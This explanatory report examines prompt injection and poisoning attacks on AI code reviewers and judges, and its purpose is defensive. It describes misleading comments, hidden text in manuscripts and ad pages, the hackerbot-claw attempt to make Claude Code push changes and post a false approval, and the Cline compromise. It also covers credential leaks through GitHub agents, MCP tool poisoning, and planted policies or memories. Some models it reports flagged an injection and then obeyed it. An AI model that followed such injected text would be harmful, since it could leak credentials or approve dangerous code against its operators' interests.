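The study has limits that could hide a modest effect. Each model reviewed each version only once, and 100 programs are too few to rule out a loss of a few percentage points. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the review contained any keyword from a list. A fooled reviewer that repeated a comment's false assurance could therefore be counted as having found the flaw, which cannot happen with uncommented code. He checked 14 reviews of the more elaborate deceptions for this error and found one case, but the sample is too small to establish the true rate. He also did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged everything would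 look robust.

Even so, the result is too consistent across eight models to dismiss, and the differences in design explain much of why the other studies found more.

| Test | Code under review | Did the prompt ask about security? | Could the attacker revise? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | 100 short programs written for the test | Yes | No | No significant effect |
| Mitropoulos and colleagues, Copilot | 34 real vulnerabilities, chosen as hard | Yes | No | 12 not rejected |
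| Mitropoulos and colleagues, Claude Code | 17 real vulnerabilities | Depended on the project | Yes | 16 approved |
| Melo and colleagues | 1,062 changes, chosen as hard | No | No | Strong models mostly resisted, weak ones often approved |

A security prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because Copilot had one and still let changes through. Thornton suggests that reviewers resist because they can check a comment against the code beside it. His programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, with the flaw in plain view. In the first experiment by Mitropoulos and colleagues, the files had a median length of 707 lines, and the typical fix changed five lines. Undoing such a fix often removes a small safety check, and whether the code still needs that check can depend on other parts of the project. A reviewer that doesn't investigate those parts can rely only on what the author says.

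This explanation also fits earlier work that Thornton cites, in which misleading comments succeeded about 76% of the time against models writing code. Those models had no finished code to check the comments against. Reviewers seem hard to talk out of a flaw they can see, but much easier to reassure about one they would have to look for. Real projects contain many of these hard-to-spot flaws, although a typical pull request is easier to judge than the ones these benchmarks selected.

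### Attempts outside the laboratory

In an early real case, the Guardian reported in July 2025 that scientists had apparently hidden text in research manuscripts to get positive peer reviews from AI systems. Such text can work even at a conference with no official AI judge, because a human reviewer may paste the paper into a chatbot. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning called the practice scientific misconduct. Peer review may be easier to manipulate than code review, since the merit of a paper is harder to check than the presence of a known bug. Thornton cites tests by Keuper in which simple hidden instructions reached success rates of up to 100% against AI-written reviews.

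A case from December 2025 had a plainer criminal motive. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed advertising reviewer. That admission is more credible because Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks and so has an interest in presenting them as serious.

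Such text appears to be rare on the web but no longer unheard of. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and found injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The largest group tried to make AI systems produce nonsense, and thousands tried to keep site owners' content out of AI systems or to expose bots. Only 502 tried to force a positive review, and 48 promoted a job candidate.

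Malicious prompt injections on the web are probably becoming more common. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports Google's finding that they rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Models seldom follow the injected instructions found on real web pages. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models a sample of 100 injected pages, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. Small models followed the injected instruction in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text and in 4.2% across all formats. Closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 trials, or 0.6%. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it.

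Plain text was the riskiest format, apparently because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. The fuller formats look safer partly because their pages were too long for some models to produce a usable summary.

These rates are far below the laboratory rates for judges, but the two are hard to compare. The laboratory attackers tailored their text to a judge, whereas 54 stock templates account for 95% of the injections on the web. The models in the web study also weren't asked for verdicts. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed text that persuades without giving orders, the kind that caused trouble in code review. The low rates are good evidence that crude injections usually fail against current models, but they are little help in predicting how well a motivated author would do if they knew which judge would read the work.

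### Whether a panel of judges helps

The standard reply is to use several judges and take a vote. Suppose an attack fools each of seven judges with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it fools a majority is

P = Σ C(7, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁷⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 4 to 7

where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of seven. If p is 35%, P is about 20%. If p is 60%, P rises to about 71%, so the panel is worse than a single judge. Voting helps only against attacks that usually fail, and the benefit depends on the judges failing separately. If they all fail together, seven judges are no better than one.

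Evidence from ordinary mistakes suggests that judges often do fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 problems about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. He then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, n is only 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6.

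The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel. An operator may not know in advance which judge is best, so a panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad one. But agreement among the judges is weaker evidence than it looks, since even unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time.

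Using models from different developers does not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

Both studies measured honest mistakes, and the results could differ for deliberate attacks. Text tuned against one model may work less well on another. Maloyan and Namiot found that their strongest attack succeeded against 19.3% of seven-member panels with mixed architectures and 26.8% of five-member ones, compared with 42.9% or more against any single judge. Mixed panels also did significantly better than panels built on one architecture. But the paper names only five models, so the seven-member panels must have included repeats or unlisted models. The researchers also did not report tuning an attack against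 a whole panel, which an attacker who knew its members might do.

The risk is greatest when the critic shares a base model with the agent it reviews. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) found that, for two models, a critic built on the same model as the planning agent reported no problem after an attack, while judges built on different models detected that the plan had drifted from its goal. Many real pipelines have this weakness, since most AI reviews of agent-written pull requests come from the same product that wrote the code.

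Judges on a panel also usually read the same text, including whatever the attacker added, but an operator can vary what each judge sees. Thornton had a model review the code with and without its comments, and counted a flaw as found if either review reported it. This found 96.1% of the flaws, compared with 92% to 94% for single reviews of the code with misleading comments. Only deleting the comments helped less, and DeepSeek Chat lost all of its apparent gain from having them.

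Thornton's best result, 96.9%, came from giving the reviewer the findings of a conventional scanner that checks code for known flaws. False claims in comments don't affect such a scanner, because it does not interpret them. But Thornton had used scanners of this kind to confirm that every flaw in his test was detectable, so the gain would probably be smaller for flaws that such scanners miss.

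## Reviewers with tools and credentials taken over by outsiders

When a reviewer can run commands, post comments or use a project's credentials, injected text can cause more than a false verdict. The harm depends heavily on what the operator has given the reviewer access to.

### From reading a change to acting on it

Many AI reviewers run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts an automated job when something happens in a project, such as when someone opens a pull request. The job runs on a temporary machine and receives a token, a short-lived credential for acting on the project. It often also receives secrets, such as the key for the AI model.

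To take over such a reviewer, an outsider has to trigger it. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request on a public project from a fork, a personal copy of the project. But GMO Flatt Security explains that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the company's coding agent inside these jobs, responds by default only to people who can already change the project's code. A project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' contributions has to relax this rule.

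The reviewer then reads what the outsider supplied. Claude Code also looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, which it treats as standing instructions from the project. If the job fetches the outsider's copy of the project, that copy includes the outsider's version of this file.

An agent that obeys instructions in an outsider's file does little harm if its job has few permissions, but one trigger setting, `pull_request_target`, gives the job the permissions and secrets of the project under attack. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes the danger of combining this setting with files from a fork. The agent then receives both the outsider's instructions and the project's credentials, and it can carry out those instructions with any tool that can change code or send data.

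### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Sharma describes a GitHub user called hackerbot-claw that searched public projects for weak automated jobs between 21 February and 2 March 2026. It attacked at least seven projects, including some at Microsoft and Datadog. Most of the attacks exploited jobs that ran an outsider's code directly or treated text such as a file name as a command, with no AI model on the defending side. One of these attacks led to the takeover of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Sharma's counts of compromised projects range from four to six, probably because some logs contain only indirect signs that the attacker's code ran.

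On 28 February the attacker tried to take over an AI reviewer at a project called ambient-code/platform. It opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter a public page of the project, push the change and post a comment falsely approving the pull request. The review job fetched the fork and ran Claude Code, the reviewer, with a prompt to read the file as the project's master instructions.

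Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused. Its review began by warning about the injected instructions and noted that every later session would load them if the file were merged. About 12 minutes after the first attempt, the attacker tried again with instructions disguised as ordinary review policy. Claude Code recognised those too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

Four configuration choices had exposed the reviewer. Sharma compares each with Anthropic's documentation.

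| Choice | Anthropic's documentation | This project | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that starts the job | Ordinary pull-request event in every example | pull_request_target | An outsider's pull request ran with access to secrets |
| Token's access to code | Read | Write | The job had permission to change the project |
| Who can start a review | No example opens it to everyone, and the security guide warns against doing so | Any GitHub user | The attacker needed no standing in the project |
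| Code that the job fetches | Fetching the fork is not recommended | The fork | The attacker's instructions arrived as trusted context |

The job's log even contained a warning that it was bypassing the permission check for hackerbot-claw, but the job carried on.

A fifth setting helped protect the project by limiting the reviewer to four GitHub commands: to view a pull request, see its changes, comment on it and list issues. The reviewer could not write files or push code, so the attack on the project's page would have failed even if the model had obeyed. A false approval was still possible, because the reviewer needed to post comments to do its job. Such a comment is weaker than a formal approval, but a maintainer or another agent might have relied on it.

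A day earlier, the same attacker targeted Datadog, a monitoring company, by opening two issues containing instructions for an AI agent that assigns incoming issues to teams. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the agent, also built on Claude Code, ignored the instructions in both. They also found that, even if it had followed them, it had no access to sensitive secrets and could not have added code or opened pull requests.

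Another Datadog project was compromised because one of its conventional jobs treated file names as commands. Datadog's AI reviewer, BewAIre, raised an alert 33 seconds after the malicious pull request appeared, but the job had already run the attacker's first command, which failed. A second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. Company-wide rules kept the attacker out of the main code until Datadog merged a fix, about 11 hours after the first pull request. An accurate reviewer that only raises alerts therefore can't protect a job that runs at the same time as the review.

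The attacker presented itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, concludes that a person directed a language model that did the detailed work. The attacker pushed a first change to one project 11 seconds after copying it, which points to automation. But someone had started ten of the account's own jobs by hand, and the choice of targets showed judgment. Whether or not a person was directing it, the attacker could revise an injection and try again within minutes.

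The two refusals at ambient-code are encouraging, but they show only how one model handled two fairly blatant attempts. An open project can't easily limit how often strangers try, and Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6.

### Real abuse at Cline

Attackers did compromise the AI agent that sorted incoming issues for Cline, an open-source coding assistant. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Like the reviewer at ambient-code, it responded to any GitHub user, but it could run shell commands, edit files and access the web.

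In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan reports that text in an issue's title could make the agent run an outsider's code, and that it did so in every test on his own copy of the project. The agent's token had few permissions, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for the model. But the agent's job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published test versions of Cline overnight. An attacker could tamper with the cache to run code in the publishing job and steal the credentials for releasing Cline to its users.

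Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no substantive answer despite several reminders, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day, but that was too late, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). The paper traces the break-in to an issue that somebody else had opened on 28 January. That person had apparently copied the method from Khan's publicly visible tests.

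Cline also tried to cancel the stolen credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, an unknown person used the credential that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads over eight hours. This counts as real abuse because people received software they had not agreed to install, even though OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Bargury thinks the evidence fits a research demonstration better than a criminal campaign.

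Cline's agent and the ambient-code reviewer ran different models and faced different instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of their tools. The tools do explain why obeying the instructions would have been more serious at Cline, where one run of outside code opened a path to the release system, than at ambient-code, where the reviewer could have posted a misleading comment.

### Proofs by researchers

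CodeRabbit, a popular AI code-review service, had a flaw that attackers could exploit without misleading the model. Nils Amiet of the security company Kudelski reported it in January 2025 and published the details that August in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025). To help its AI reviewer, the service ran conventional code checkers on each pull request. One of them, Rubocop, could load and run code from the project it was checking. It ran outside CodeRabbit's sandbox, on a production server with the company's secrets in its environment.

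Amiet started a free trial, opened a pull request on his own project and received those secrets. They included keys for AI models, a database password and the private key that CodeRabbit used to act on its customers' GitHub projects. He estimates that this last key gave him read and write access to a million repositories, some of them private. That figure is CodeRabbit's own count of repositories under review, which probably includes some on other platforms, so the key may have given access to fewer. The service had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub alone.

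While the attack ran, CodeRabbit's AI reviewer posted a comment warning of a critical security risk. The warning was correct, but the service had already run the dangerous code, so a better model would not have helped.

This was a demonstration by researchers, and Amiet stopped after confirming access on a few installations. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) states that an investigation found no evidence of malicious activity or access to customer data. The company disabled Rubocop within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved Rubocop into the sandbox within twelve. Another AI reviewer, Qodo Merge, also had this weakness. Amiet's *How We Exploited Qodo* (2026) describes how his team took over one of Qodo Merge's servers and obtained an administrator's key to its cloud account.

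"Comment and Control", published in April 2026, describes an attack made through the model itself. Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University demonstrated it on three agents that run on GitHub, and all three vendors confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The details in this table come from Guan's own account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

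| Agent | What the outsider controlled | Where the credentials came out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request's title | A review comment or the job's log |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | A public comment on the issue |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | A commit in a pull request |

Of the three agents, only Claude Code Security Review is a dedicated reviewer. The Copilot attack needed a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot, whereas the other two attacks could start automatically. Guan notes that GitHub normally withholds secrets from jobs started by a fork's pull request, so attacks through pull requests mainly endanger projects that have chosen to expose secrets to those jobs.

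All three agents leaked the credentials through GitHub. A firewall that blocked every other site would not have stopped this, because a reviewer has to send its results to GitHub. Guan got past such a firewall in Copilot, along with a filter for sensitive data in its environment and a scanner for secrets in its commits.

The vendors' fixes left the basic arrangement in place. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, blocked the command Guan had used, and told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google added warnings to its agent's instructions, and GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle, although he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*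 points out that none of the companies issued a public advisory, so people using older versions may not have known they were exposed.

More cases followed within months. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code's GitHub Action could expose a job's secrets when it read untrusted content. The Hacker News (2026) described another way to attack the same tool, which the researcher RyotaK had demonstrated only in his own test projects. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed they could take over agents in the three companies' own GitHub projects. In OpenAI's case, SC Media reports, an agent that looked for duplicate issues could leave a file that manipulated a second agent. The AI Now Institute demonstrated in 2026 that an untrusted software library could lead Claude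 Code and OpenAI's Codex to run malicious code during a security review.

Researchers have demonstrated far more takeovers of reviewer agents than have been confirmed in real attacks, partly because researchers publish their successes while credential thieves have reason to stay quiet. The demonstrations show that these takeovers work on real products, but not how often criminals carry them out.

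### Limiting what a hijacked reviewer can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A basic code reviewer reads a change and returns an opinion, so it doesn't need write access to the code or an unrestricted command line. Guan recommends listing the tools an agent may use and refusing everything else. A list of forbidden tools, like Anthropic's fix, fails as soon as an attacker finds an unlisted tool that does the same thing.

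The operator can also separate the model from the credential used to carry out its decision. In an example from Hamsen and colleagues, a model sorts pull requests into three categories. The model can read one file and write its answer to another. Ordinary code then checks that the answer is one of the three permitted words, and a later step, which alone holds the GitHub token, applies the label. An attacker who controls the model can choose the wrong label but can't use the token for anything else.

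A reviewer could return its verdict in the same way. This would prevent theft and unauthorised changes, but a false "approve" would still pass the check because it is a permitted answer. Where an approval counts towards a merge, an attacker who controls the verdict can still help get a harmful change merged, so the operator needs another check on risky changes.

Reviewers should also take their instructions from the project's accepted code, not from the change under review. At ambient-code, Claude Code advised requiring a maintainer to approve any edit to CLAUDE.md. That would protect later sessions, but the reviewer had already read the altered file before anyone could approve it. In July 2026, GitHub decided to let Copilot's reviewer load custom instructions from the branch under review, which creates a similar opening wherever outsiders can submit changes.

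Amiet advises operators to assume that an outsider will run code through one of the reviewer's tools. Amiet also recommends running those tools in a sandbox without the service's secrets, and with no network access unless they need it. Cline's case shows that isolation also has to cover shared storage. Khan recommends that jobs holding release credentials not use caches, and that test versions be published from a separate account whose credentials can't release the main product.

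Keeping every secret out of the reviewer's environment is difficult, because something has to hold the key for the AI model. A separate service can hold the key and pass requests along, so the reviewer never sees it. If that isn't possible, the key should give access only to the model and be easy to replace. After a leak, the operator should test that the old credential no longer works. That test would have exposed Cline's mistake before the unauthorised release.

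The AI Now Institute goes further and advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. A reviewer of public contributions would then have to give up tools that often improve its judgments. Running the project's tests on an isolated machine and passing only the results to the reviewer would preserve much of the benefit, although the contributor could still tamper with the tests.

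## Poisoned tools, retrieved documents and memory

A reviewer that never reads an outsider's text still relies on other evidence, such as test results from a tool, a coding standard it looks up or a note from an earlier review. If an attacker has tampered with one of these sources, the reviewer can follow its rubric carefully and still give the wrong verdict. Searching the pull request for injected text would miss the tampering, because it is in the source the reviewer consulted.

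| Source | Who can write to it | When the judge reads it | How long the corruption lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The tool's supplier, or anyone who can change its software | On connecting to the tool, usually before starting work | Every session until someone corrects the description or disconnects the tool |
| Tool output | The supplier, or whoever controls the data the tool returns | After calling the tool | Usually one review, unless the judge stores the result |
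| Retrieved document | Anyone who can publish or upload to the collection the judge searches | When a search returns it | As long as it stays in the collection and matches searches |
| Long-term memory | The judge itself, prompted by something it read, and anyone who shares the store | When a later case resembles the stored entry | Until someone deletes it |

An attacker who plants one lasting entry can affect many verdicts, including those on work by people unconnected to the attack. But the attacker gives up control over whether and when the judge reads the entry.

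### Tool poisoning through the Model Context Protocol

Copilot's reviewer and many other agents get outside tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. When an agent connects, each server sends the names of its tools, plain-language descriptions of them, and notes on their inputs. All of this goes into the model's context, as do the replies when the agent calls a tool. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), a malicious server can therefore influence the model when the model is planning, filling in a tool's inputs, or reading the result.

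The first public demonstration was Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). A malicious description of a tool that supposedly added two numbers led Cursor, a coding assistant, to read private access keys on the user's computer and send them to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog did not show the keys. In another test, a malicious description changed how the agent used a trusted email tool from a different supplier, so that every message went to the attacker. Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change its descriptions after the user has approved them, which the company called a "rug pull".

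These demonstrations did not involve evaluators, but a reviewer with MCP access reads tool descriptions in the same way, so a hostile description from one supplier could presumably change how the reviewer uses a trusted test runner from another.

An early benchmark, MCPTox, contained 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that more capable models were often easier to exploit on it. That is no longer true in general. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models and 12 agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, but the rate was 0.4% against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. Newer Claude models resisted attacks better than older ones, whereas attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against its predecessor. Training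 against such attacks probably explains more of the difference than capability does. However, the scenarios came from published techniques, and some models may have been trained on similar ones, so a new attack could succeed more often.

The 22.9% figure covers outcomes of very different severity. The planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker in 12.1% of the successes. In most of the others, the agent made the call the attacker wanted, but the test tool did not send anything. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the instructions as a prompt injection and then followed them.

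The choice of framework made much less difference than the choice of model. Nine of the twelve frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none checked tool descriptions for instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to check them, but it caught only 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It could not detect attacks that arrived in a tool's reply.

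They reported the problem to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control a server, and that Microsoft's documentation treats servers as trusted. This is a fair point about a server that was malicious from the start, since the user chose to install it, but a weaker one about a server that changes later. Microsoft itself has warned about that case, in guidance that TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) dates to 30 June. It describes how an upstream maintainer could alter an approved tool's description and redirect an agent as effectively as by changing the agent's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the protocol's July revision leaves developers to enforce more of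 the security themselves.

Better models will not prevent every tool-poisoning attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on a related system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. In three conditions where the attack relied on a persuasive description, average success was 13 to 18 points lower with the newer models. Where the malicious tool only had to be present, success stayed at 94% or higher.

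### When a tool returns a false result

These tests all measured data theft or unwanted actions. A judge can also reach a wrong verdict without any hidden instruction, if a tool reports that a check passed when it failed.

The closest test of this is *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nine models. In one group of scenarios, a server returned fabricated validation results to get past a security check. The attack succeeded 26.7% of the time on average. It never worked on GPT-5.5, but worked in 6.7% of trials on Claude Opus 4.7 and 66.7% on a small Llama model. The models were agents carrying out tasks, not dedicated reviewers, but like reviewers they had to decide whether to accept evidence they had not produced.

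The rates are rough because each model had only 15 trials. They also depend on an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which decided whether each attack had succeeded. When GPT-5.5 rescored a sample of judged trials from across the benchmark, the two models agreed on 84.2% of them.

A model can reject a false result only if there is some sign that it is false, such as a conflict with other evidence. A report that looks exactly like the tool's normal output might fool even the best models in the test. An attacker who breached a security scanner's supplier could produce such a report.

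Invariant Labs recommends that agents record a fingerprint of each tool description and refuse to continue if it changes. This guards against silent changes to the description, but not against a tool that keeps its description and starts returning false results. For important checks, the operator needs a second source that the same supplier does not control, such as another scanner or a fresh run of the tests on a separate machine.

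### Documents that a judge looks up

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for the passages closest in meaning to a question and adds them to the model's context. A judge might use it to check a medical claim against guidelines or a code change against company rules. An attacker who plants a document in the collection needs it to rank highly in the search and then influence the judge's answer.

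Earlier attacks suggest that poisoning takes few documents. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) cite one, PoisonedRAG, that steered more than 90% of outputs with as few as five planted documents. In another, MemoryGraft, about 10 planted records in a store of 110 (9%) led to harmful retrievals about 48% of the time, so the share of planted records in a collection is a poor guide to their influence. Neither attack targeted an evaluator.

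A judge should be harder to mislead when it has other evidence to compare. This fits the earlier search experiments in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, where a model recovered most of its accuracy when good results could follow an early bad one. But a company's internal store may contain only one document on a given rule.

### A planted policy that becomes the rule

Ahad and colleagues studied the effect of planting a document that looks like a company policy. In their test system, one agent retrieved policies, a second summarised the obligations in them, and a third wrote a report for executives. All three shared a store that held 90 genuine documents and kept its contents between sessions.

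The attacker had no access beyond uploading a document, which many employees and some outsiders can do. The document was written to look like a compliance rule, and following it meant including customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibit. The store did not record where documents came from, so later sessions retrieved the planted one alongside genuine policies and treated it as trusted guidance. The agents then broke the real rules while apparently trying to comply.

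Of 70 planted documents, 65 increased violations by the main model, gpt-oss-20b. In 59 of those 65 cases, the model's reasoning cited the document as its authority. Four other small models showed a similar effect. In a longer test with 14 of the most effective documents, the share of outputs without a violation fell to 19.3% of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there through session 20.

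The harm Ahad and colleagues report depends heavily on how they measured it. A literal search found the prohibited field in 19.5% of outputs, while a combined measure that included an AI judge's reading found it in 87.7%. They explain that the identifier can be present in meaning without appearing by name. That may be true, but most of the reported harm then depends on one model's interpretation.

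The paper's abstract also reports that four safety classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints. The detailed results give 508 checkpoints, and two of the classifiers did detect something. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, while WildGuard flagged 30% of them and about 14% of the documents at upload. The researchers had designed the documents to pass such filters. The result is still a serious warning about filters that look for hostile wording, because these documents contained none.

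### Mistaking poisoned memory for a misaligned model

A company that finds its agents breaking the rules may blame the model and retrain it. If the cause is a planted document, the violations will return because the document is still there. Ahad and colleagues call this the misattribution gap.

The paper tested three automated methods for diagnosing failures on 64 failures caused by planted documents. One method attributed all 64 to the model, the result the paper emphasises. Another attributed 32 to memory and 32 to the model. The third gave an ambiguous answer every time. All three came from research on which agent in a team caused a failure, not whether memory or the model was responsible. The results show that these methods are unreliable for this purpose, but one designed for it could do better.

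Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model alone can distinguish poisoned memory from a misaligned model. They argue that for any log from a system with poisoned memory, a misaligned model with clean memory could have produced an identical one. The argument works only if the auditor neither examines the memory nor changes it. The logs in the proof include the documents the agents retrieved, and the model's reasoning usually cited the planted one. An auditor who followed that citation and asked who wrote the document would have a good lead on the cause.

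A stronger test is to remove documents one at a time and rerun the system. If the violation disappears, the missing document probably caused it. This method identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 clean ones. These figures come from the last of six runs. Between runs, the researchers adjusted the method and replaced a troublesome test document, so the method may do somewhat worse on new cases.

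It is uncertain how far the findings extend to an AI judge. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, the store was small, and the agents' job was to find policies and apply them. A judge's job is similar in that it also applies rules it receives from elsewhere. A stronger model might notice that a new policy contradicts its instructions, but it would have no reason to object to a plausible rule on a subject the instructions do not cover.

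### Planted memories that have little effect

A model does not always use a false memory that is retrieved for it. A 2026 student project at Stanford University used reinforcement learning to train a model to plant false facts in a financial assistant's memory. The planted entry was among the five memories retrieved in 96.5% of 600 trials, but the assistant gave the false answer in only 53 trials (8.83%). The attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when the assistant also had some of the user's account records, and 10.7% of the time when it did not.

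These results probably differ from Ahad and colleagues' more because of the kind of entry than because of the models, which were small in both cases. The assistant often had a true value to compare with the false one, while the agents had no obvious correct answer to compare with the made-up policy and no independent way to check it. By the same reasoning, a false fact about a piece of code should do less damage to a reviewer than a false rule about what deserves approval.

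Even a low success rate can matter when the entry persists. If a planted memory changes an answer with probability p each time it is relevant, the chance that it does so at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 8.83%, this reaches 60% after ten uses. But the rate in the Stanford project ranged from 24% for the user's pay to zero for two of the six facts. Calculating each fact separately and averaging the results gives about 42%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, so they probably overstate the attacker's chances, because an entry that fails to influence a model once may well keep failing.

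Genuine memories also offer some protection. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that answers questions about hospital patients and shares one memory among all its users. An ordinary user, acting as the attacker, tried using only questions to make the agent give other users the wrong patient's data. The table shows how often this worked.

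| State of the memory | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty at the start, up to 3 entries retrieved | 62% | 53% |
| 6 genuine entries, up to 3 retrieved | about 6% | 0% |
| 6 genuine entries, up to 5 retrieved | 20% | 13% |
| 6 genuine entries, up to 10 retrieved | 38% | 27% |

Two of the six genuine entries concerned the targeted patient, and retrieval tended to return these instead of the planted ones. Retrieving more entries brought back the planted ones as well. The attack in the last two rows used four planted queries instead of two, but that change alone had no significant effect. The experiment involved only one pair of patients. Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital's much larger memory to be safer. However, an attacker could choose a patient, or in code review a part of the project, with few entries in the memory.

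The attempt to filter the agent's memory is direct evidence about evaluators, because a guard model rated each new entry. Its rating fed into a trust score from 0 to 1 that decided whether the agent would store the entry. With GPT-4o mini as the guard, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including genuine ones, so the agent could not learn from experience. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one the maximum score. The attacker had deceived the guard, and a later filter based on the same scores would have removed nothing.

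### Attempts to poison the memory of real assistants

Companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants remember. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind website buttons that offer an AI summary. When a user clicks the button, the assistant receives a prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

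An assistant that compares products is an evaluator because its recommendation is a ranking, so the campaign is the clearest real attempt to corrupt an evaluator through its memory. But the number of prompts does not show how many assistants changed their recommendations. Microsoft's figure of 31 is the number of companies that planted the prompts, but Ahad and colleagues mistakenly cite it as evidence of 31 organisations stuck in a cycle of pointless retraining.

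### A code reviewer with an altered rubric

Suppose the reviewer in the code-review example keeps notes on the project's standards. One note requires it to trace how the rest of the project uses any login code that changes. An outsider plants a false note that requires it to check only the changed lines. The reviewer may have saved the false note from an earlier pull request, mistaking it for a project convention, or the outsider may have uploaded it to a document store that the reviewer searches.

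Months later, someone proposes a change that removes a safety check from the login code. The pull request contains no injected text or false claims. The reviewer retrieves the false note, checks only the changed lines and approves. The reviewer is a deceived evaluator, because it is still trying to apply the project's standards. Telling it to ignore the author's description would not help, because the false rule in the note appears to come from the project.

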